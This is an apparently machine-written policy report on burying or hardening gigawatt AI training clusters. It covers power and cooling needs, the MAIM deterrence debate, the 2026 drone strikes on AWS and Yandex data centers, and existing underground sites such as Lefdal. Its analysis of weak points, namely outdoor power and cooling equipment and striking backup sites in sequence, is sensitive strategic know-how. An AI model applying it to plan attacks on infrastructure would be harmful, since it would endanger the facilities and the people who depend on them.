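# Underground and hardened data centers for frontier AI training

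## What a frontier training cluster is and why states consider burying one

An underground data center is a computer facility inside rock or soil, such as in an old mine, a tunnel system or a purpose-dug cavern. A hardened data center is built or altered so that it keeps working after an attack, or so that its owner can repair it quickly. It may be underground, or it may stand on the surface behind thick concrete or with its vital equipment duplicated and spread out. States have long hardened command posts, arms factories and nuclear plants, including Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Since 2025, writers on AI and national security have debated whether a state could do the same for the computers that train the strongest AI models.

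Those computers form a training cluster, a large group of AI chips wired together so that they can train one model. The finished model is a long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which the run can restart. These copies are easy to store elsewhere, so in an attack on the cluster the owner mainly loses machinery and time, and the machinery is the part that is hard to put underground.

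### What the site contains

The basic unit of a training cluster is the rack, a cabinet full of chips. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses Nvidia's NVL72 as its standard example. This rack holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training. It is a little over 2 meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor. Its processors use over 100 kilowatts (kW), enough for 100 American homes, while a rack in a non-AI data center commonly uses about 10 kW.

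Training spreads one model over many thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. Operators therefore pack the chips close together and connect the racks with fast cables and switches. They can spread a run over several distant sites, but this adds points of failure. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would stay the norm for another two years, though it was far from sure.

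Air can't carry away this much heat from such a small space. Instead, coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a water circuit in the building. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, then removes the heat from that water. Some chillers transfer it to a second water loop that ends in a cooling tower, where part of the water evaporates. Others blow outside air over hot coils. Moving waste heat out of a site and into air, water or rock is called heat rejection. At today's sites, the equipment for it stands outdoors in rows large enough to see in satellite images.

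Electricity arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, where transformers step the voltage down. Many sites also have their own power plants, usually gas turbines. The Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas plant and connect to the grid later. Diesel generators cover interruptions, and the plans for one of Anthropic's data centers include 238 of them.

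### How large the largest sites are

The largest AI data center now running is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at about 946 MW, then the Abilene site at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

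The figures cover only IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. To include cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, so New Carlisle as a whole probably needs about 1,240 MW at its peak.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity has doubled every seven months, from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. It has grown faster than power because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Nearly all the record holders are American. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This gap is one reason most of the strategic debate treats the United States as the defender and China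 as the attacker.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical site costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, with most of the money going to computing hardware.

### The reference cluster

This report uses a single reference cluster to make tunnels, chillers and power plants easier to compare. The cluster draws 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of electricity in total and must shed 1 GW of heat, because its computers, pumps and chillers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

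A 1 GW cluster could power at most about 8,300 racks at 120 kW each, a round figure for the NVL72 class, but cooling also needs some of that power. If the site draws 1.2 times the power its racks use, 833 MW is left for computing, enough for about 6,900 racks with some 500,000 GPUs. If it draws 1.4 times as much, 714 MW is left, enough for about 6,000 racks.

Power per rack affects the rack count even more than overhead does. AI racks now draw 30 to 250 kW, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and at 250 kW the count falls by half.

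| Power per rack | All power to racks | Overhead factor 1.2 | Overhead factor 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 10,000 racks | 8,300 | 7,100 |
| 120 kW | 8,300 racks | 6,900 | 6,000 |
| 250 kW | 4,000 racks | 3,300 | 2,900 |

The heat is 1 GW in every cell of the table, so denser racks reduce the floor area needed but not the cooling. Even 8,300 racks placed side by side with no aisles would cover only about 4,200 square meters, less than a soccer field. The Abilene site covers more than 450 soccer fields, which means most of a gigawatt site is something other than computers.

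With an overhead factor of 1.2, the reference cluster has about as much IT power as Abilene has today, so it is a large site but no longer a record one. It is also larger than any single training run currently needs. Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw*, built on Epoch AI's data, puts the largest run so far at just over 100 MW, and big sites often divide their chips among several jobs. A state that wanted to shelter only one run of that size would need roughly a tenth of the reference cluster. That may not be enough in five years, because the power needed to train a frontier model has grown about twentyfold since 2020.

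### Four levels of threat

"Hardened" only has a clear meaning relative to a specific threat. The mildest is small drones, which carry up to several tens of kilograms of explosive, enough to wreck a transformer, a row of chillers or a stretch of roof. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts. Concrete walls, netting and spare parts help considerably against such attacks.

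Cruise and ballistic missiles come next, with warheads of several hundred kilograms. An ordinary data center is a warehouse whose roof offers no real resistance to them. The next level is conventional penetrators, which are bombs or warheads with heavy steel cases that dig into earth, rock or concrete before they explode. The defense against them is a thick overburden, the rock and soil above an underground space. Nuclear weapons are the top level. A burst at or just below the surface sends a shock through the ground that can collapse chambers too deep for any conventional bomb to reach.

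Protection against one level of attack may be worth very little against the next. A reinforced roof that stops a drone offers little resistance to a penetrator, and a cavern safe from penetrators may still collapse under a nuclear strike. Every buried site also has tunnel entrances (portals), air shafts, power lines and cooling equipment at the surface. An attacker who can't reach the underground rooms can attack these and stop the site from working, even if every rack is intact. Military planners call this functional defeat. The defender's last resort is sealed operation, in which the site closes all outside connections and runs on stored supplies.

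Burying a data center doesn't protect it from every attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks what China might do to American AI projects, from least to most severe: cyberattacks; covert sabotage, such as cutting fiber-optic cables or grid connections; assassinations of researchers; conventional missile strikes; nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure; and a high-altitude nuclear burst whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and the grid across the continental United States. Rock overhead doesn't help against the first three. It might protect the chips from the pulse, but it would do little for the public grid that powers them.

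The case for burial also depends on which attackers can reach the site. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes data centers as large, fixed, expensive targets that depend on local power, water and data lines, which an enemy can also hit. But most American and Chinese sites are inside their own country's borders, and the paper argues that this protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. So for a cluster in Texas, for example, the drone threat comes mostly from saboteurs, and the case for deep burial rests on the possibility of a war between great powers.

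### MAIM and the objection from hardening

The best-known argument that a data center could start a war comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that no great power could safely let a rival get it alone. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance this way would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by hacking or, if necessary, by force. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects anyway, and recommends managing the threat properly, which could keep all sides from racing.

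The arrangement depends on clusters being easy to hit, and critics soon pointed out that they might not stay that way. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* raises two concerns about burial. Rivals might not notice an underground site, in which case they would not know when to act. Even if rivals knew about the site, they might be unable to destroy it, since a sufficiently motivated military project could move into hardened facilities.

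In 2025 RAND, the American policy research organization, published a response by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. The three also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because halting a program hurts a state about as much as losing it to sabotage. If they are right, hardening looks rather attractive, because it is the one course that might let the state keep its program.

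Mazarr reaches roughly this conclusion and recommends that the United States hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure, alongside a mutual promise not to attack. On this view, the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, and MAIM would give up that stability by permanently keeping first strikes as an option. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient AI ecosystem, so that the country can ride out the transition whatever course it takes.

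Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the burial objection coming. Their original paper already answers that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, would cost far more, would be very hard to cool and would be miserable to refit when new chips came out. The first of these claims is worth putting into numbers. Epoch AI found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to their first gigawatt. A site that would normally take two years would then take six to ten. Even the plans that Epoch AI now tracks, which imply that the record will double only about every 16 months until 2028, would put the record eight times higher after four extra years, if growth kept up that long. The buried gigawatt would open as a minor site. (It could still be a useful one, if the surface sites were gone by then.)

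*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states "cannot easily" place frontier data centers underground because the facilities are so large and give off so much heat. It adds that a state that tried would drain resources from its own research, and that building underground while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions and give rivals time to respond. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending the original paper, argues that a country could simply threaten to sabotage any large underground data center during construction.

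That last reply is a good one, but it allows that a finished bunker might work and depends on someone being willing to attack a building site. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that states reach understandings not to fortify their AI projects, which would have little point if fortifying were hopeless. This leaves the weaker claim that burial is slow, expensive and conspicuous.

Underground data centers are relevant to two of the three steps in Delaney's forecast. The first step is that China comes to expect that American superintelligence would leave it powerless (about 70% likely). The second is that China then attacks hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the third is that the United States backs down (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney lists underground data centers as a reason to doubt the third step, since a country that can keep training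 has less reason to give in. They should also lower the probability of the second, because an attack that fails to cause six months of delay does not count.

Both sides of this dispute rely on assumptions about how to power and cool a buried cluster, but neither works them out in detail. The precedents for burial, Fordow above all, are misleading in one respect. A centrifuge plant is valuable and compact, but it needs only megawatts of power, while a frontier cluster needs a thousand megawatts or more. Even an enrichment plant that drew 10 MW would use one hundredth of the power of the reference cluster and give off one hundredth of the heat, which a few ventilation shafts and a small cooling plant can handle. The cluster's builders would have to bring in as much power as a large city uses, and remove the same amount of heat, through the openings they leave in the rock.

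## What the 2026 strikes on data centers broke and how their owners responded

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf, and in October Ukrainian drones hit data centers in Russia. Most of the computers in them ran cloud services, meaning storage and computing that other companies rent, and only a few trained AI models. The strikes are good evidence of which parts of a data center fail under attack and how long the owner needs to replace them. They don't show whether a bunker would withstand an attack, because the data centers were ordinary buildings above ground. The strikes also led two governments to consider putting data centers underground.

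### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, first told customers that "a localized power outage" had caused the loss of part of its UAE region, in a March 1 notice relayed by Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). The next day it expected recovery to take at least another day. By March 3 it had disclosed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

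AWS said the strikes damaged buildings, disrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression that caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A server that survives the blast and the fire may therefore still be ruined by water.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers, or groups of them, that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, which broke the standard recovery plans. AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move them out of the Middle East. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026)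 reported that AWS said on April 30 that restoring the two regions would take several more months.

On September 15 AWS gave up on restoring data stored only in one of the three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that the Bahrain damage covered several zones and exceeded what AWS designs its services to withstand. In March AWS had reported only one damaged facility in Bahrain, so either later attacks added to the damage or the company had underestimated it. Most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy.

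### The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, runs search, email, taxis, payments and a cloud business from six main data centers. Ukrainian drones hit three of them in four days: Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. The first strike started a fire and shut Sasovo down completely, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Vladimir also shut down, and Kaluga lost several modules, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

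The effects spread beyond Yandex. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists failures at news websites, an airport and the glucose-monitoring services that some people with diabetes rely on. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money, and people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

Yandex had prepared for the loss of only one site. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* reports that the company regularly ran drills in which it shut down one of the six data centers and moved the load to the others. After the third strike, the cloud platform went into emergency mode, and one industry analyst took this to mean that Yandex had no spare capacity left. AWS had planned for much the same kind of loss in the UAE. Such backup plans work well against accidents, which rarely happen to two distant sites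 in the same week, but an attacker can choose to hit the second site because the first is down.

The facilities hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity. By November 11 Yandex had restored most services, but full repairs could still take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that the company wrote off 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, perhaps 100,000 terabytes. Yandex said customers who used its backup tools lost nothing, so the same tools would protect a training checkpoint.

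On October 14 drones also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo. According to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026), the bank planned to finish it in early 2027, with about 120,000 servers on 60,000 square meters. Photos suggest the strike damaged the building. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were running normally. The site had not opened, so those services probably didn't depend on it. Several nearby houses lost power, and NV's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026) reports that the raid also targeted energy infrastructure next to the site.

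Balakovo matters to the argument over burial because the threat to sabotage a bunker during construction works only if some state is willing to attack a building site. Ukraine attacked one there, although it was already in the fifth year of a full-scale war. The October strikes also weaken the idea that a data center is fairly safe inside its own country's borders, since Yandex's sites were hit in wartime despite being inside a nuclear power.

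### Which parts failed first

AWS's customers lost power before anything else. In Bahrain, AWS was still trying to restore electricity on the evening of March 2, according to a copy of its status log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). A drone may cut power by hitting a transformer or a generator, but crews may also switch off the supply to fight a fire, so a power cut doesn't necessarily mean that a drone hit the power equipment. Within days of the Yandex strikes, some Russian operators were upgrading the defenses around equipment outside their buildings, which they seem to have concluded is the weak point.

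Fire can also do damage well away from the flames. Many Yandex sites use free cooling, in which fans pull outside air through filters and blow it past the servers. Four specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) argued that the fans could pull in soot. Soot conducts electricity, so particles that settle on a circuit board can bridge neighboring contacts and burn it out. Combustion products can corrode the metal, and cleaning the machines could take months.

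The specialists were convinced that the fires had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity, including three supercomputers used to train AI models. On October 26 Yandex said that none of the three had been damaged. This claim is hard to check from outside, and Yandex had reason to play down the damage because its customers had just lost service. But Yandex had seen the machines, while the specialists were inferring damage from the cooling design. Soot could in principle ruin AI chips, but this case doesn't show that it did.

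It should matter less at a liquid-cooled frontier cluster, since the same specialists said that liquid-cooling components hold up better in a fire. But such a cluster can't run for long without its outdoor cooling equipment. The newest data center listed by Yandex Cloud (2026) has 40 MW for 2,800 racks, or about 14 kW per rack. It would take 25 such data centers to match the power of the reference cluster, whose racks each draw about 120 kW. With that much heat in each rack, an operator who loses the chillers has to shut down the racks very quickly, even if no drone has hit them.

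Small warheads were enough to stop a site if the weapons were typical attack drones, which carry up to several tens of kilograms of explosive each. Reports of the strikes identify the weapons as drones but don't give the weight of the explosive or the number of drones that got through. In Bahrain, a near miss stopped a site. It is much less clear that small warheads can destroy most of the computers inside. Yandex recovered 97% of its cloud customers' data and, by its own account, all three of its training machines.

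That difference matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to delay a training run. If the chips survive, the delay lasts only as long as it takes to replace transformers, chillers and cables, or to move the chips elsewhere. If the chips are destroyed, the owner also has to wait for new ones.

### How long replacement takes

Industry sources told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that replacing Yandex's lost equipment could take up to six months, though Yandex gave no date. They also said it would be nearly impossible to buy large numbers of servers before the end of 2026. In Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026), one consultant blamed a global shortage of computing power, especially AI chips. The supercomputers would have been even harder to replace. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which are designed in America and hard for Russia to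 buy, and the specialists who warned about soot thought that finding new ones could take years.

Six months is also the delay that Delaney's forecast requires for a Chinese attack on American AI to count. The Russian figure doesn't apply directly to an American company, which could order from Nvidia without middlemen but would need far more hardware, up to about 500,000 GPUs if an attack destroyed the entire reference cluster. It would also be buying in the same tight market. AWS faced no sanctions, but it was working in a war zone, and its recovery was still incomplete after six months. For a badly damaged gigawatt site, six months looks more like the minimum delay than the average.

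Losing one site for six months would not set American AI back by six months, because the other large sites would keep running. An attacker would have to hit several of them to cause a delay that long. Yandex's experience suggests that the damage starts to accumulate once several sites are hit.

### What owners have already done

Yandex moved all three of its supercomputers to new computing sites, the company said in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). This was possible partly because the three machines are independent and can stand in different places. But on October 26, eighteen days after the first strike, Yandex had yet to bring them back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The owner of the reference cluster could not copy this response without another gigawatt of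 idle power and cooling, plus trucks for some 6,900 racks.

Yandex also opened new cloud zones at undisclosed locations and turned on backups by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* (November 12). Keeping a location secret is easy for a 40 MW building but would be much harder for a site that draws as much power as a large city. Other Russian operators have started putting up anti-drone netting.

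### The UAE's redesign

The UAE is revising its plan for a 5 GW AI campus on 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion, about as close to the reference cluster as any real project. Construction began in 2025. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened the site in a video that included a map of its location, which had not been public.

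Two people familiar with the plans expect this first gigawatt to go ahead at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. The other 4 GW will probably be spread across several sites around the country. If each new site held 1 GW, it could still train a large model by itself, and the UAE would lose a fifth of its planned capacity in a successful strike on one.

The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. It will probably add blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling. The backup systems may be the most useful of these, since power and cooling failed in March.

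Officials are considering building some of the facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Most of the country is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north or northeast. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the specifics were under continuous review.

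### Russia's recommendations and Rostelecom's plans

Russia has gone further on paper. In late October its digital ministry approved recommendations that sort critical data centers into three classes, which The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) describes:

| Class | Which data centers it covers |
|---|---|
| K1 | Strategic sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour |
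| K2 | Sites behind economically or socially important systems in a region or industry |
| K3 | Corporate sites whose failure would mainly hurt the company |

Russia's Digital Development Ministry recommends putting K1 sites that are still under construction underground or in bunkers, with protection that keeps the cooling and power running as well as the server halls. For existing sites, it recommends making them harder to see from the air and surrounding them with layered defenses, which could raise prices for customers by up to 10%. The recommendations cover planned, unfinished and working data centers, whoever owns them, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). The ministry has approved them, but they remain recommendations, and approval does not mean that any underground construction has begun.

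The classes also fit AI training badly. If a cluster that only trains models went offline, government offices would not notice within an hour. Read literally, the criteria would put most such clusters in K3, which does not require a bunker, even if the state valued the finished model highly. Officials could make an exception.

Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans to build underground data centers, company sources told the newspaper Vedomosti (Meduza, *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers*, November 2, 2026). Another source said Rostelecom was in talks with the mining company Nornickel about building one together. The sources thought such a site could withstand drones and certain missile strikes. Rostelecom regards burial as a last layer of protection after backups and dispersal. Experts expect it to offer the space to government and corporate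 clients for backing up data. Storing backups underground is much easier than training AI there, because storage needs little power and gives off little heat.

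## Data centers already operating underground

Rostelecom would not be the first company to put a data center underground. Others have run them in old bunkers and mines for years, and a few have dug new space for them. The closest precedent for a buried training cluster is Lefdal, a former mine in western Norway whose customers include developers of large language models. It has about 40 MW in operation, or 4% of what the reference cluster draws.

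### Bunkers and old mines

Most underground data centers occupy caves, mines or military shelters that already existed, as Miller (2026) notes in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*. One of the most famous is Pionen, about 30 meters below Stockholm in a civil defense bunker from 1943. The internet provider Bahnhof runs it and has hosted WikiLeaks there. Its backup power comes from German submarine diesel engines. The Rucloud data center in Korolyov, near Moscow, uses a Soviet military bunker that went off combat duty in the early 1990s. Massive airtight metal doors divide it into separate compartments, according to *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (ServerNews, 2026). Mount10's "Swiss Fort Knox" in the Alps and Cyberfort's sites in England also occupy former military bunkers.

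Iron Mountain's site in Boyers, Pennsylvania, was a working limestone mine from 1902 until the early 1950s. The company now stores documents and film there and rents out 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 square meters) of data center space to customers in finance, government and healthcare, according to *Corporations dig deeper* (Jones, 2025). At Rennesøy in Norway, the operator Green Mountain has six halls inside a mountain where NATO stored ammunition until 1997. DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026) dates the start of commercial operation to 2013.

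These sites show that ordinary servers can run underground for many years. But their customers mainly want secure storage and steady service, which are much less demanding than AI training.

### Space dug for servers

Oracle opened a cloud region in Jerusalem in October 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, the data center has four floors and 14,000 square meters, 50 meters below ground. Much of that depth is concrete floors and air rather than rock overburden, because five levels of parking and a 17-story building stand on top of the servers. The Jerusalem Post reported that Oracle aimed the site at customers including Israel's defense industry, government and banks. Oracle later announced a second data center in Israel, nine floors underground.

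The Chinese internet company Tencent dug tunnels for a data center into a hill about 100 meters high in Guizhou province. The tunnels cover more than 30,000 square meters of a 51-hectare site, according to the South China Morning Post. They have five entrances, each about 15 meters high. Tencent planned to keep its most essential data in the tunnels, Data Center Dynamics reported. The complex has room for 300,000 servers, with only a sixth of them inside the hill and the rest on the surface, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023).

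NED's Alpha campus in Netanya, Israel, is closer in design to an AI bunker, though a small one. The company planned to open it in autumn 2026 with 18 MW for computing and add another 9 MW later. Globes' *NED, Levinstein begin construction of Netanya data center* describes a fortified underground complex with liquid cooling for cabinets of 100 kW or more, roughly the density of the reference cluster. Another Israeli operator, MedOne, runs four underground data centers and says they can work at full capacity for 72 hours without interruption. Its next campus, in Kfar Yona, has two data centers on three underground floors covering about 30,000 square meters, according to Data Center Dynamics.

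### What the owners prepared for

Outside Israel, owners of underground data centers rarely mention bombs when describing what they offer. Data Center Map's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* lists biometric access control, round-the-clock monitoring, a very low risk of natural disasters and natural protection from electromagnetic pulses. But Capacity (2023) reported that when Lefdal expanded its power supply in 2023, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to keep people and drones away. That looks like a good decision after the strikes in the Gulf, where power failed first. Still, protecting data centers against missiles "has not been the top priority" for the industry, the security consultant John Bekisz says in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. Companies worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives.

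Israeli operators advertise protection from missiles. Oracle's manager in Israel said the Jerusalem site could take a direct hit from a rocket or a missile and keep running, according to The Algemeiner's *Oracle Opens First of Two Cloud Data Centers in Israel* (2021). The manager didn't say how large a missile. In its Data Center Map listing, NED promises that Alpha will withstand a direct hit by a small missile and a near miss by a medium or heavy one. The design therefore covers drones as well, but NED doesn't promise that Alpha would withstand a direct hit by a medium or heavy missile. Neither company mentions penetrators.

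Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells bunkers to businesses, builds 200 feet (60 meters) underground with concrete walls nine feet thick. The physicist Jonas Mureika told Jones that a missile would still damage such a bunker if it hit directly or landed within about 1,000 feet.

The Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a military command post in Colorado in service since 1967, houses computers and communications equipment inside a granite mountain and was designed to survive a nuclear attack. It shows that a state can protect some computers this heavily, but a command post needs only a tiny fraction of the computers in a training cluster.

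### Lefdal

Lefdal, a former olivine mine, reopened as a data center in 2017. Its halls are 60 meters below sea level and 700 meters inside a mountain, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025). Neither number measures the thickness of the rock overhead, which depends on the shape of the mountain. In the old mine tunnels, an "avenue" 330 meters long connects "streets" that are 13 meters wide, 16 meters high and up to 100 meters long. The operator puts up data halls inside the streets like ordinary buildings.

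The site's new owner, 3i Group, says in a filing to Norway's competition authority, *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), that the site's customers include AI developers training large language models, large cloud companies and the research arms of financial institutions. According to the filing, about 98% of the customers have their headquarters outside Norway. Mercedes-Benz and Infosys have also moved computing there, according to Rittal's *Lefdal Mine*.

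The best-documented machine in the mine is Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer. It belongs to Sigma2, the state-owned company that provides Norway's research computing, and stands in a 400-square-meter hall. The American company HPE built it with liquid cooling (HPE, 2025). Olivia is a very small AI machine, with 304 Nvidia GPUs and a power draw of 219 kW, slightly less than that of two of the reference cluster's racks.

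The halls can take much denser equipment than Olivia. *The Norwegian Solution* (Andersson, 2026), a slide deck by the mine's chief commercial officer, shows a hall with 10 MW of liquid-cooled computers at 300 kW per rack. That is two and a half times the density assumed for the reference cluster, so about 33 racks could use the whole 10 MW. The slides show what Lefdal offers, and customers may run their racks at lower power. Liquid cooling works the same way underground, as long as the heat can be carried away.

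Lefdal also provides evidence on the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that a buried cluster would be very difficult to refit. The company sets up a custom hall in 9 to 16 months. It expects AI hardware to arrive within three or four years in single units about 6 meters long and 3 meters wide, weighing 16 metric tons, and is already planning wider doors and stronger floors. Moving such units through a street 13 meters wide looks manageable. Moving them into a bunker with narrow tunnels and blast doors would be much harder, so the objection applies more to bunkers of that kind than to sites like Lefdal.

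### Whether cold rock saves on cooling

People who sell or write about underground data centers often say that the cold rock helps cool the servers. Jones writes that lower underground temperatures reduce the equipment and energy needed for cooling, and DLA Piper says much the same about Rennesøy. Cold rock does keep an archive cool. Iron Mountain's mine stays at 53 to 55 °F (12 to 13 °C) all year, which suits paper and film, and the few lights and people inside add little heat.

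A data hall gives off far more heat than the surrounding rock can absorb. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the layer next to a warm hall heats up and then absorbs less. After a year, a hall in typical hard rock kept 18 °C warmer than its surroundings would lose only about 5 to 8 watts per square meter of wall. One of Lefdal's longest streets has about 5,800 square meters of wall, floor and ceiling. The rock around it would therefore absorb about 30 to 45 kW, less than half the heat from one 120 kW rack, while a full hall in that street gives off 10 MW.

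Lefdal releases its heat into the fjord next to the mine. An older deck also titled *The Norwegian Solution* (Andersson, 2021) describes the system. Two sets of pipes bring in seawater at 9 °C, which absorbs heat from a closed freshwater circuit and flows out at about 20 °C. At those temperatures, removing 40 MW of heat takes nearly a cubic meter of seawater per second. Rennesøy works the same way, with water from 100 meters down in its fjord.

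Lefdal guarantees an overhead factor of 1.15, slightly better than Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 for Google and Amazon. But a surface building on the same shore could use the same water. The mine itself provides a smaller benefit. ABB, which supplied equipment for the site, points out that because the halls are below sea level, the operator doesn't need powerful pumps to lift the water to the heat exchangers.

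Tencent's tunnels are cooled with outside air instead of fjord water. *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, a case study by the contractor Vertiv, describes cooling units that use evaporating water to help transfer the servers' heat to outside air. It reports an overhead factor of 1.10 at best, lower than Lefdal's. An underground data center in Helsinki sends its waste heat to thousands of homes, according to Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025). All of these methods need pipes or air passages to the outside.

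### How far the largest site is from a gigawatt

Published figures for Lefdal differ widely, mostly because some count running capacity and others count what the mine might eventually hold. Computer Weekly reported in 2020 that the site advertised room for 200 MW and had 10 MW in operation. BeBeez wrote in December 2025 that Lefdal was using 80 MW. Three months later the buyer, 3i Infrastructure, put operational capacity at 37 MW, with another 43 MW under contract and under construction. The July filing rounds both figures to 40 MW. The lower operational figure is the better one to use, because 3i was paying about €300 million for a majority stake and had good reason to check.

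| Site | Status | Power | Share of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal | Running, mid-2026 | 40 MW | 4% |
| Lefdal | Running and under construction | 80 MW | 8% |
| Lefdal | Planned, two levels of the mine | 200 MW | 20% |
| Lefdal | Hoped for, three levels | 400 MW | 40% |
| Tencent, tunnels only | Running | about 20 MW (estimate) | 2% |
| NED Alpha, first phase | Due autumn 2026 | 18 MW | 2% |
| Techtonic Titan-4, Israel | Planned, status uncertain | 16 MW | 2% |

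The estimate for Tencent assumes 50,000 servers at 400 watts each. The sources for Pionen, Rucloud, Iron Mountain and Oracle's Jerusalem site describe depth, floor area or security but not power. Titan-4 comes from the Israeli company Techtonic, which said the site would survive a direct hit by a long-range missile, according to Data Center Dynamics.

The reference cluster is about 25 times as large as Lefdal is now. If Lefdal's 40 MW covers only the computers, as capacity figures for rented space usually do, cooling and other overhead bring the total to about 46 MW and the ratio to 22. After the current construction, the cluster would still be more than ten times as large.

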